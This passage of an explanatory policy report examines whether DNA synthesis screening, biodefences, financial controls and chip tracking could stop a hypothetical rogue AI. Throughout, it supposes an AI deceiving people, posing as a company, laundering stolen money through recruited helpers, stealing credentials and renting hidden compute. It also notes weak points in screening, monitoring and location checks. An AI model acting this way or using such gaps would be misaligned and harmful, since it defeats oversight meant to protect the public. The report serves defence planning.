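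NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes rules that take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

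The rules for benchtop machines may matter most in the long run, because a laboratory that prints its own DNA has no outside supplier to check the order. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This requirement doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Science's reporting, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins as saying that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to.

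Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to. This is the most important gap where rogue AI is concerned, since an AI posing as a start-up wouldn't apply for a federal grant. NIST's duties also depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford, whom 王 also cites, expects it to have a lot to do in very little time.

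Congress could close the gap. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce regulate the gene synthesis trade. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, with audits and tests in which inspectors pose as dangerous buyers. Senators introduced it in January 2026, and in November NTI was still urging Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027.

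Screening of synthetic DNA is still voluntary in Britain. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA there, but it has no penalties of its own. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law, possibly by amending existing legislation.

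The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal, in the text published by the Council of the EU, describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the regulation as a proposal in April. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* (2026) reported that national governments agreed a position on an accompanying directive in June. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

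None of this binds suppliers elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and warns that customers could route orders through the most permissive country. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards. That would work for large exporters, but a small company that sells only at home would have no reason to change.

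### How much screening catches

Published tests have found gaps in suppliers' screening. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped material that good screening should have stopped. The researchers had deliberately tried to evade the checks, as a capable attacker would. In October 2025, another team showed in Science that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software. Hindustan Times notes that this team worked only on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and that the screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The fixes are encouraging, but they also mean that a supplier whose software passed a test last year may fail one this year.

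The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9) and 28% would not.

A buyer who could keep trying would eventually find one of the 28%, so what happens after a refusal matters. The barrier model from the discussion of superintelligent attackers applies here. Suppose half of all refusals lead the authorities to the buyer. Each attempt then succeeds 28% of the time and ends in capture 36% of the time, so the buyer has a 44% chance of eventually getting the material (0.28 / 0.64). If every refusal led to capture, the chance would fall to 28%, and only having more suppliers that screen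 well could lower it further. The US requirement to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI is therefore worth as much attention as the software. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are weak, since the calculation assumes that buyers choose blindly.

Screening looks cheap relative to its benefits. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent, and they expect similar results in the US. Any such ratio depends on a guess about how often someone would cause a catastrophe without screening, so it is much less certain than the cost. Free, open-source screening software has kept that cost down.

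Even perfect screening would leave gaps because, as Gronvall points out, people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. DNA suppliers are also an imperfect chokepoint because there are many of them, and some purposes can be served by substitutes. Esvelt welcomes the new US policy because it will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its key wording vague. Partial screening is still useful as one of several defenses.

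### Laboratories that work for an AI

An AI that can't run physical experiments itself could hire a contract laboratory, which runs them for paying customers, or send instructions over the internet to an automated one. Today's automated laboratories still rely on staff, who could notice an odd request. As machines take over more of the work, fewer people will see each experiment, so laboratories will have to check for suspicious requests when they take orders.

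Contract laboratories could use much the same tools as DNA suppliers. They can check who the customer is, have a qualified person review risky requests, and keep records of what they made and where they sent it. Experiments are harder to review than DNA sequences, though, because a sequence can be compared with a list of dangerous ones, while the same routine procedure may be used in a cancer study or to make a weapon. If a customer splits a project between several laboratories, each one also sees only its own part. The customer's identity and overall purpose are therefore more informative than any single instruction.

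The new US policy covers such a laboratory only if it takes federal research money. Washington increasingly regulates contract laboratories, but out of concern about Chinese ownership. The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) describes growing restrictions on American dealings with Chinese biotechnology companies, including a list of "companies of concern" due by 18 December 2026. A defence against rogue AI would require checks on a laboratory's customers and what they want made, which an American-owned laboratory could fail as easily as a Chinese one.

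A rogue AI might also use human helpers to set up its own laboratory. Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident. Sellers of specialised equipment could help the authorities find such laboratories by reporting unusual buyers.

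Efforts to keep biological weapons out of a rogue AI's reach will sometimes fail. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

### Buterin's eighteen-fold cut

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them. Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that technology already under development would make this kind of "clean victory" much less realistic.

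His argument turns on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. If R is above 1, an outbreak grows. If it is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that telling people at once that they are infected could cut it by 3 as they go into quarantine, and that a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by 1.5:

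4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is the usual test case because it is among the most contagious diseases known. In a population without immunity, one case infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.67 and 1, so at worst the number of cases would hold steady. Buterin estimates the combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x" and concludes that even measles could no longer spread, but a 10-fold cut would not be enough to stop it.

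| Cut in transmission | Measles, if R starts at 12 | Measles, if R starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The factor of 4 for air is easy to justify in a single room. If the air is well mixed, the amount of virus in it depends on how fast an infected person breathes it out and how fast it is removed. If a classroom gets two changes of fresh air an hour, and filters and lamps add the equivalent of six more an hour, the virus is removed four times as fast and the amount in the air falls to a quarter. Filters trap the particles that carry the virus, and ultraviolet lamps damage the genetic material inside them. The lamps are usually mounted to shine across the upper part of the room, because conventional germicidal ultraviolet harms eyes and skin. Ultraviolet of a shorter wavelength, known as far-UVC, penetrates skin much less and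 may be suitable for shining directly on people. Filters and lamps do little to protect two people talking face to face, because the virus reaches the second person before the room's air has been cleaned.

Across a whole society the factor would be smaller, because people also infect one another in places without filters. The three factors also overlap. Suppose a disease has an R of 12, with 8 of the 12 infections happening in public buildings and 4 at home. Clean air in public buildings cuts the 8 to 2, for a total of 6. Quarantine alone might also cut the 8 to 2 and leave the 4 at home, again for a total of 6. Together they cut the 8 to 0.5 and the 4 at home remain, so R is 4.5. Multiplying the two halvings would give an R of 3, which is too low because both measures act only on infections in public buildings.

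The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem is real. Multiplying the factors is right only if each measure cuts the same fraction of whatever the others leave behind. Measures can also help each other. When clean air keeps cases low, for example, health workers have time to trace each one. Nobody has tried Buterin's combination on a whole city, so his 18 is best read as a guess about what might be achievable. He calls the arguments in his post speculative and thinks his numbers are far from the theoretical limit.

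A smaller cut would still help a lot. If nobody is immune, one case leads to about 1.9 million new cases in the fifth round of infections when R is 18 (18^5), but only about 19 when R is 1.8. The outbreak still grows at the lower rate, but slowly enough for other defences to catch up.

But an R below 1 doesn't protect the people whom the attacker infects directly. Each of them leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) cases, counting their own, which is three if R is 0.67 and ten if it is 0.9. An AI that released a pathogen in many places at once could still do great harm. An engineered pathogen might also start with a higher R than measles.

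### Warning, masks and vaccines

The attack in AI 2027 depends on nobody noticing it until it is too late. The PCR tests used during the Covid-19 pandemic would be little help in detecting a new virus, because they copy only sequences the laboratory already knows to look for. Other methods sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or airport air, and can pick up a virus that no one has seen before. Buterin thinks that enough of this monitoring would make it very hard for a biological weapon to spread worldwide undetected.

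The system gives earlier warning if it can detect rarer infections. If cases double every three days, spotting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected, instead of one in 100, gives about 20 more days of warning, or nearly seven doublings. Detecting rarer infections requires reading far more genetic material, most of it from harmless bacteria, and someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is a threat.

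Masks can protect people between the alarm and the arrival of a vaccine, even before anyone understands the pathogen. A tight-fitting respirator filters out most airborne particles, whatever they contain. If a country has stockpiled reusable respirators for the people who run its power stations, water plants and hospitals, they can keep working during an outbreak that would otherwise keep them at home. A stockpile bought after the alarm would probably come too late, as many hospitals found in early 2020.

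Vaccines take longer. Scientists designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first mRNA vaccines until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between. AI may speed up both, but a trial still has to wait for people's immune systems to respond, and factories have to be built in advance. An attacker could also release several pathogens together, and each would need its own vaccine, whereas clean air and masks work against all of them.

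Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's tasks include speeding up vaccine research and making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Putting filters and lamps into millions of existing buildings is a different kind of job, closer to a home insulation programme than to research.

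### Whether the defences would be ready, and in whose hands

Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures, though technically feasible, are unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. But he argues that in the world of AI 2027, where the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps and filters in our buildings.

This reply is a fair answer to that particular scenario, but it is less help against a rogue AI in general because it depends on the building boom coming before the attack. An AI that could make a pathogen in 2028 wouldn't have to wait for robot factories, and buildings would still have today's ventilation systems. Like his case for cybersecurity, the reply also assumes that defenders have AI nearly as capable as the attacker's. If one system were far ahead, or if several turned against people together, defenders would have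 no comparable AI to install the protections.

Buterin names three conditions of his own. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, and the attacking AI can't control all of them. That AI must not be able to hack every country's defences and disable them at once. It also must not control what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. The second condition gives engineers a reason to keep biological defences simple. A filter with a fan and a wall switch still works after an AI has taken over the building's network, while a central system that controls the air in a thousand offices would be a target worth attacking. Alarm sensors need a network, so they are more exposed than the filters.

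He still expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever anyone does, and his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or tiny killer drones. He hopes for deterrence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing. This is less reassuring if the AI only wants to coerce people, since it then doesn't need to kill everyone.

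## Can financial controls stop a rogue AI from getting and using money?

A rogue AI would need money to hire laboratory technicians, order DNA or rent servers. Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges already follow rules meant to keep money away from criminals, and many of these rules would also apply to an AI. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the international standards behind these rules. Different controls apply when someone steals money, tries to hold it or spends it.

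### Catching stolen money

In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and asks an employee to send a payment to a new account. An AI that writes well could do this without breaking into a bank. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing $3.05 billion this way in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. Reported losses to internet crime of all kinds came to $20.9 billion.

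A bank's first defence is to compare each payment with the customer's past behaviour. If a company has paid the same forty suppliers for years and suddenly sends $400,000 to an account that opened last week, the bank may call to ask why. Banks in the euro area must also check that the payee's name matches the account. Delays help because a bank can easily stop a payment it hasn't sent yet. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. But customers want fast payments, and EU rules require instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds.

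After a fraudulent transfer, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. An FBI team speeds this up by contacting the receiving bank directly. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad. However, these cases covered less than 6% of the losses victims reported that year, and the frozen money was about 3% of those losses. The speed of transfers is also a problem, as the FBI notes that a single hijacked account can send 50 or more payments to different accounts at once.

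These defences work best when a victim notices the theft. If an AI earned its money through remote work, there might be no victim to complain, since an employer who receives good code on time has little reason to ask who wrote it. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people abroad to get remote IT jobs under false identities and earn money for its weapons programme. Christina Chapman, an American who kept laptops for such workers in her Arizona home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States, went to prison in 2025. Her scheme brought in over $17 million from more than 300 companies.

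### Faces, documents and legal names

The AI then has to keep its money somewhere. Before serving a customer, a bank must establish who they are through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. It typically asks for a legal name and an official document, and if the customer applies online, it may compare a short video of their face with the photo on the document. A company has to name its directors and the people who ultimately own it. KYC checks are based on the assumption that every account can be traced to a person. A rogue AI has no face or identity documents of its own, so it would have to fake them or use someone else's.

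Faking an identity has become much easier. The FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, published in 2025, describes criminals who combined details from stolen documents with their own to create hybrid identities, then used these to open accounts and get past facial recognition. In another case, criminals faked a video conference with a company's senior executives and told its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. In what police describe as an arms race, banks have responded with "liveness" checks, which look for signs that a real face is in front of the camera.

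Some identity checks rely on digital signatures, so a convincing fake picture isn't enough to pass them. A modern passport contains a chip that many phones can read. The issuing government digitally signs the chip's data, and an AI can't produce that signature without the government's secret key. If banks insisted on reading the chip, the AI would need a real passport and a person who matched it, so it would have to recruit someone or steal from them.

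Criminals already get people to move money through their accounts, and some of these people don't know they are taking part in a crime. In March 2025, a senior citizen in Missouri who was buying a property followed fake payment instructions and sent over $1.3 million to another person's account. The FBI found that the account's owner was also a victim, and that scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The owner could have passed any KYC check honestly. Scammers also send couriers to collect cash and gold from victims' homes. Victims lost $312 million to this type of fraud in 2025, across about 725 complaints. An AI could use account owners and couriers in the same ways without meeting them.

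A rogue AI might not need to organise the laundering itself. Scammers often outsource laundering, according to Outlook Business' *A new FATF report warns that AI-driven deepfakes have "industrialised" cyber-enabled fraud*. AI could also manage the people who help launder the money. In one FATF scenario, AI agents recruit hundreds of account holders and move millions of dollars a month through their accounts and online gambling sites. The FATF says several of its scenarios come from real cases but doesn't say which ones.

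Banks are best placed to find these borrowed accounts. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000. The receiving bank pays half, which gives it a reason to look for suspicious accounts among its customers.

### Watching for unusual payments

After a customer opens an account, the bank monitors its transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. The FATF's list of warning signs includes money that leaves as soon as it arrives and several supposedly unrelated customers using the same device. These signs don't depend on the customer having a face or a real name, so monitoring is a more promising defense against an AI than KYC.

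The difficulty is that almost all payments are innocent. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, 100 of which are criminal. Its software catches 80% of the criminal payments and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will raise about 10,080 alerts, of which 80 are real:

80 ÷ (80 + 10,000) ≈ 0.8%

Someone has to investigate every alert, or the bank has to raise the threshold for alerts and miss more of the real cases. AI can help review them. The FATF describes a bank that asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled one in a fake document from an earlier customer, and the business was probably fictitious.

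An AI forger could take more care over its backgrounds. The FATF also warns that criminals could train AI on ordinary customers' transactions to make their own look normal, or have it study the warning signs that authorities publish. A rogue AI might not have to pretend much, because businesses normally rent servers and pay freelancers. Monitoring works best when customers behave oddly for the kind of customer they claim to be, and an AI could claim to be a kind that fits its behaviour.

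### Cryptocurrency and sanctions

Cryptocurrency lets the AI avoid banks for a while. Anyone who holds the secret key to a wallet can receive and send coins, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. If no exchange or other company runs the wallet, which the FATF then calls "unhosted", nobody does a KYC check.

Spending the coins is harder, since most landlords, laboratories and technicians want ordinary money. An exchange that converts coins into dollars is supposed to identify its customers. Under the FATF's Travel Rule, when it makes a transfer to another exchange, it must also send the names of the payer and the payee. But Richard M. (2026), in *FATF Finds Travel Rule Enforcement Lagging in 2026 VASP Update*, reports that 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law have never taken supervisory or enforcement action under it. The FATF (2026) sees progress but also significant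 gaps. An AI refused by one exchange could try another, as it could with DNA suppliers.

Criminals increasingly use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins accounted for 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, according to the FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), cited in Starr (2026). Their stable price would make them convenient for an AI with bills to pay, but the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens in any wallet, including an unhosted one. No issuer can freeze bitcoin, but its price might halve before the AI had spent it. Transfers of either kind usually leave a permanent public record that investigators can study.

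Sanctions could stop an AI from spending money that the authorities had already found. Governments publish lists of people, organisations and wallets that nobody may deal with, and banks and exchanges check their customers against them. This assumes there is somebody to put on the list. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes different users' coins to hide where they came from. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because the service's unchangeable code couldn't be owned or controlled by anyone and therefore wasn't property. A court might see an AI's wallet differently, since someone probably owned the money before the AI took it. Governments would still benefit from deciding in advance who may freeze assets that no person or company takes responsibility for.

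### How much human criminals lose

Nobody knows exactly how much criminal money authorities confiscate, but all the estimates are low. A United Nations official quoted in CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions Session 4* (2023) said governments confiscate less than 1%. In the European Union, organised crime earns at least €139 billion a year and authorities confiscate less than 2% of it, according to a working paper described in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. Statewatch's *EU* (2016) quotes a Europol estimate that authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1%.

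Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, is more pessimistic. He estimates, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), that the rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion criminals make each year, or 0.1%, and cost businesses over $300 billion. All these percentages are uncertain. Europol acknowledges in *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* that most member states don't collect central statistics on what they seize, and estimates of criminal earnings depend on many assumptions. The true rate might be several times higher, but that would still be very low.

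A seizure rate works like a tax. If authorities seized 2% of all stolen money, an AI that wanted to keep $1 million would have to steal $1.02 million. If they seized 58%, as in the cases the FBI's team acted on, it would have to steal about $2.4 million. If an AI needed $10 million, that would be one part in 300,000 of Pol's $3 trillion.

These rates don't count people who never tried to launder money because it looked too difficult. They may also be a poor guide to how an AI would fare. Criminals want to enjoy their money, so they buy houses and cars that connect it to their names, while an AI could spend everything on servers and staff. But a criminal has at least one real identity and perhaps a relative they can trust. An AI would have to leave its money with strangers, who could keep it with little risk of being sued.

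### Agents with permission to pay

Banks could once treat automated behaviour as a warning sign, but this is becoming useless because customers now ask AI agents to shop and pay bills for them. Banks will often be dealing with a machine, so they need to know who is responsible for it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer sign a digital "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy. Other companies can check the signature before they accept the payment.

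Alan Chan and colleagues suggested IDs for AI systems in 2024, and Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2025 how people could delegate authority to AI agents by extending the standards that websites already use for logins. In a payment system built on these ideas, a bank would first identify a person or company in the usual way, then issue a credential to their agent. The owner would sign a statement of what the agent may do, such as spend up to $500 a month on office supplies until December. A shop would check the credential and the limits, and the bank could cancel the credential at any time. The owner would be liable for what the agent did.

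A rogue AI could avoid the scheme by pretending to be a person. To prevent that, shops would have to refuse anyone without either an agent's credential or proof of identity, which would mean identity checks on nearly all online purchases. The AI could also steal a credential, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected other people's logins, or obtain one through a paid helper. Or it might already have one, because its owner hadn't noticed it doing anything beyond its assigned work. The scheme would be most useful in that last case, since a bank that spotted the problem could call the owner and stop all the agent's payments within seconds.

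People would lose some privacy under this scheme, because whoever issued the credentials might see every medicine and political book that an agent bought. Cryptographers can reduce this problem by letting an agent prove that an accountable person is responsible for it without revealing the name, which the issuer would disclose only under a court order. This would hide customers' names from shops, but a government that ignored its own courts could still force the issuer to reveal them.

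It would also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity and that 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money provider. If buying or selling through an agent becomes normal, a refugee without papers could lose access to much of the economy. Governments could exempt small payments, as the FATF lets them relax the Travel Rule for transfers below $1,000. But an AI with a thousand wallets could still move a lot of money in small payments. Capping the total each wallet can spend without identification would help, provided the AI couldn't keep opening new wallets.

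### What the money would buy

An AI could probably get some money despite all these controls. The harm it could do depends partly on what that money could buy. Suppose it rents chips at $2.50 an hour each, or about $21,900 a year, and each chip runs ten copies of the AI, as in the earlier illustration of Karnofsky's argument.

| Money available | Comparable sum | Chips for a year | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
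| $123,000 | Average reported loss to business email fraud | 6 | 56 |
| $17 million | Income from Chapman's scheme | 780 | 7,800 |
| $1.5 billion | Theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 | 68,000 | 680,000 |
| $657 billion | 31 times all losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | 30 million | 300 million |

Fraud could not come close to paying for Karnofsky's 300 million copies. To run that many, an AI would have to earn the money openly, take over hardware that others had paid for, or make its software much more efficient. Financial controls therefore limit how many copies it can run, although most of the limit comes from the amount of money available to steal.

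The Bybit theft is more worrying. The FBI attributed it to North Korean hackers, and an AI with similar skills might steal as much in an afternoon. It would then have to convert $1.5 billion in closely watched coins into rented chips, and exchanges, stablecoin issuers and sanctions would matter most at that stage. They would matter much less if the AI had only $123,000 to spend. That would cover over 700 attacks at $168 each, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardened network, and it might also pay a few technicians. An AI that planned to coerce governments with a single weapon might never need enough money to attract attention.

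For these smaller sums, the controls are useful mainly because they leave a trail. In April 2025, a month after the theft in Missouri, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank remembered the earlier freeze and warned the sender's bank, which recalled the payment. If one payment in a hundred exposed an AI's whole operation like this, the AI would have a 37% chance of making 100 payments undiscovered (0.99^100), but less than a 1% chance of making 500. Many criminal gangs make far more payments than that and survive for years, so the chance that a payment exposes the whole operation is probably much lower than one in a hundred, or else the gangs keep their accounts separate enough that losing one doesn't expose the others. An AI could also separate its accounts in this way.

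A financial trail also helps only if investigators follow it in time. Agents can take over a network in minutes, while a suspicious activity report may go unread for weeks. Investigators would also need to know what to look for. Existing warning signs come from fraud, drugs and terrorism. A rogue AI's company might look different, with hardly any staff, no office and almost all its income spent on computing power, but many honest start-ups also fit that description.

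## Can access to computing power be screened?

A rogue AI that gets money past the banks' checks still has to find someone who will sell or rent it chips. Computing power is harder to replace than money, because a trained model cannot act or copy itself without chips to run on.

### Few makers and large buildings

A chokepoint is a resource with few suppliers and no good substitute, so whoever controls it also controls much of what depends on it. Advanced AI chips fit this description much better than synthetic DNA. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. Most of the chips go into large data centres, which use so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.

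*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Under this policy, called compute security, officials would know where every high-end chip is and keep chips away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper argues that this could work because chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects that officials can track. It also reports a 96.5% correlation between computing power and AI models' performance on benchmarks.

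The correlation matters less for a rogue AI, because it has already been trained and mainly needs chips to run on. The comparison with uranium is also imperfect, since chips, unlike enriched uranium, can be rented by the hour over the internet, and a single server may be enough to run a capable model, while a bomb takes many kilograms of enriched uranium.

### Registers and smuggling

To keep track of chips, Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. A company with a good record could skip the licence if it reported every resale or move to the authorities. Inspectors would compare the chips in a building with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify the disposal of broken or obsolete chips to prevent secret resale.

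Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. This is plausible for a site with 100,000 chips, which needs more than 100 megawatts. It is less plausible for a few dozen eight-chip servers, which draw roughly 10 kilowatts each and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

Governments have put parts of this system in place. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to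 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Smugglers have reportedly moved hardware on a large scale despite earlier export rules. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At a round price of $300,000 per eight-chip server, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and a charge is not a conviction, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much gets through.

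Chinese companies can install smuggled chips openly once they arrive, but a rogue AI would need somewhere to run tens of thousands of chips without the local authorities or the power company asking questions. Hiding a few dozen servers would be much easier.

### Timing a chip's reply

A register records where a chip should be, and the chip can help prove that it is there. Each chip could hold a secret key. A computer at a known location would send the chip a random number to sign with that key, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 600 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer.

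Several such computers can narrow down the location. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one warehouse from the next. The secret key is easier to attack than the timing measurement, because anyone who extracts it can answer from another machine at the approved site.

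Hendrycks and colleagues propose further controls in firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A chip could shut down outside its approved region or without a regular signed authorisation. Firmware could also restrict a chip to connecting with others on an approved list, which would make it harder to build a large cluster out of smuggled parts. They expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, but not to stop all smuggling.

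On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that sends readings to Nvidia. The two newest generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties.

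Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed in early December to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

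The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, though he has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both sides of the lobbying include companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, as some of the security companies that support the bill sell location technology.

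The bill could also require very little. It lets the Commerce Department choose between location signals, inspections and other mechanisms, and gives it up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so a company that knew the date could prepare for the visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

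Even perfect tracking would only show where a chip is. A rogue AI could rent a chip in Virginia instead of smuggling one out, so the company renting out the chip also has to know who is using it.

### Asking who the customer is

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The rule would not have covered American customers, so an AI could have avoided it by using an American shell company.

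The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission if they train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. A rogue AI that only ran existing models would not be training anything on that scale. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general law that makes cloud companies identify customers who rent AI chips.

A narrower US rule for data centres around the world took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which issued it, says it should stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power equivalent to more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or certain other places.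 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this threshold applies across data centres that share work, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer between them.

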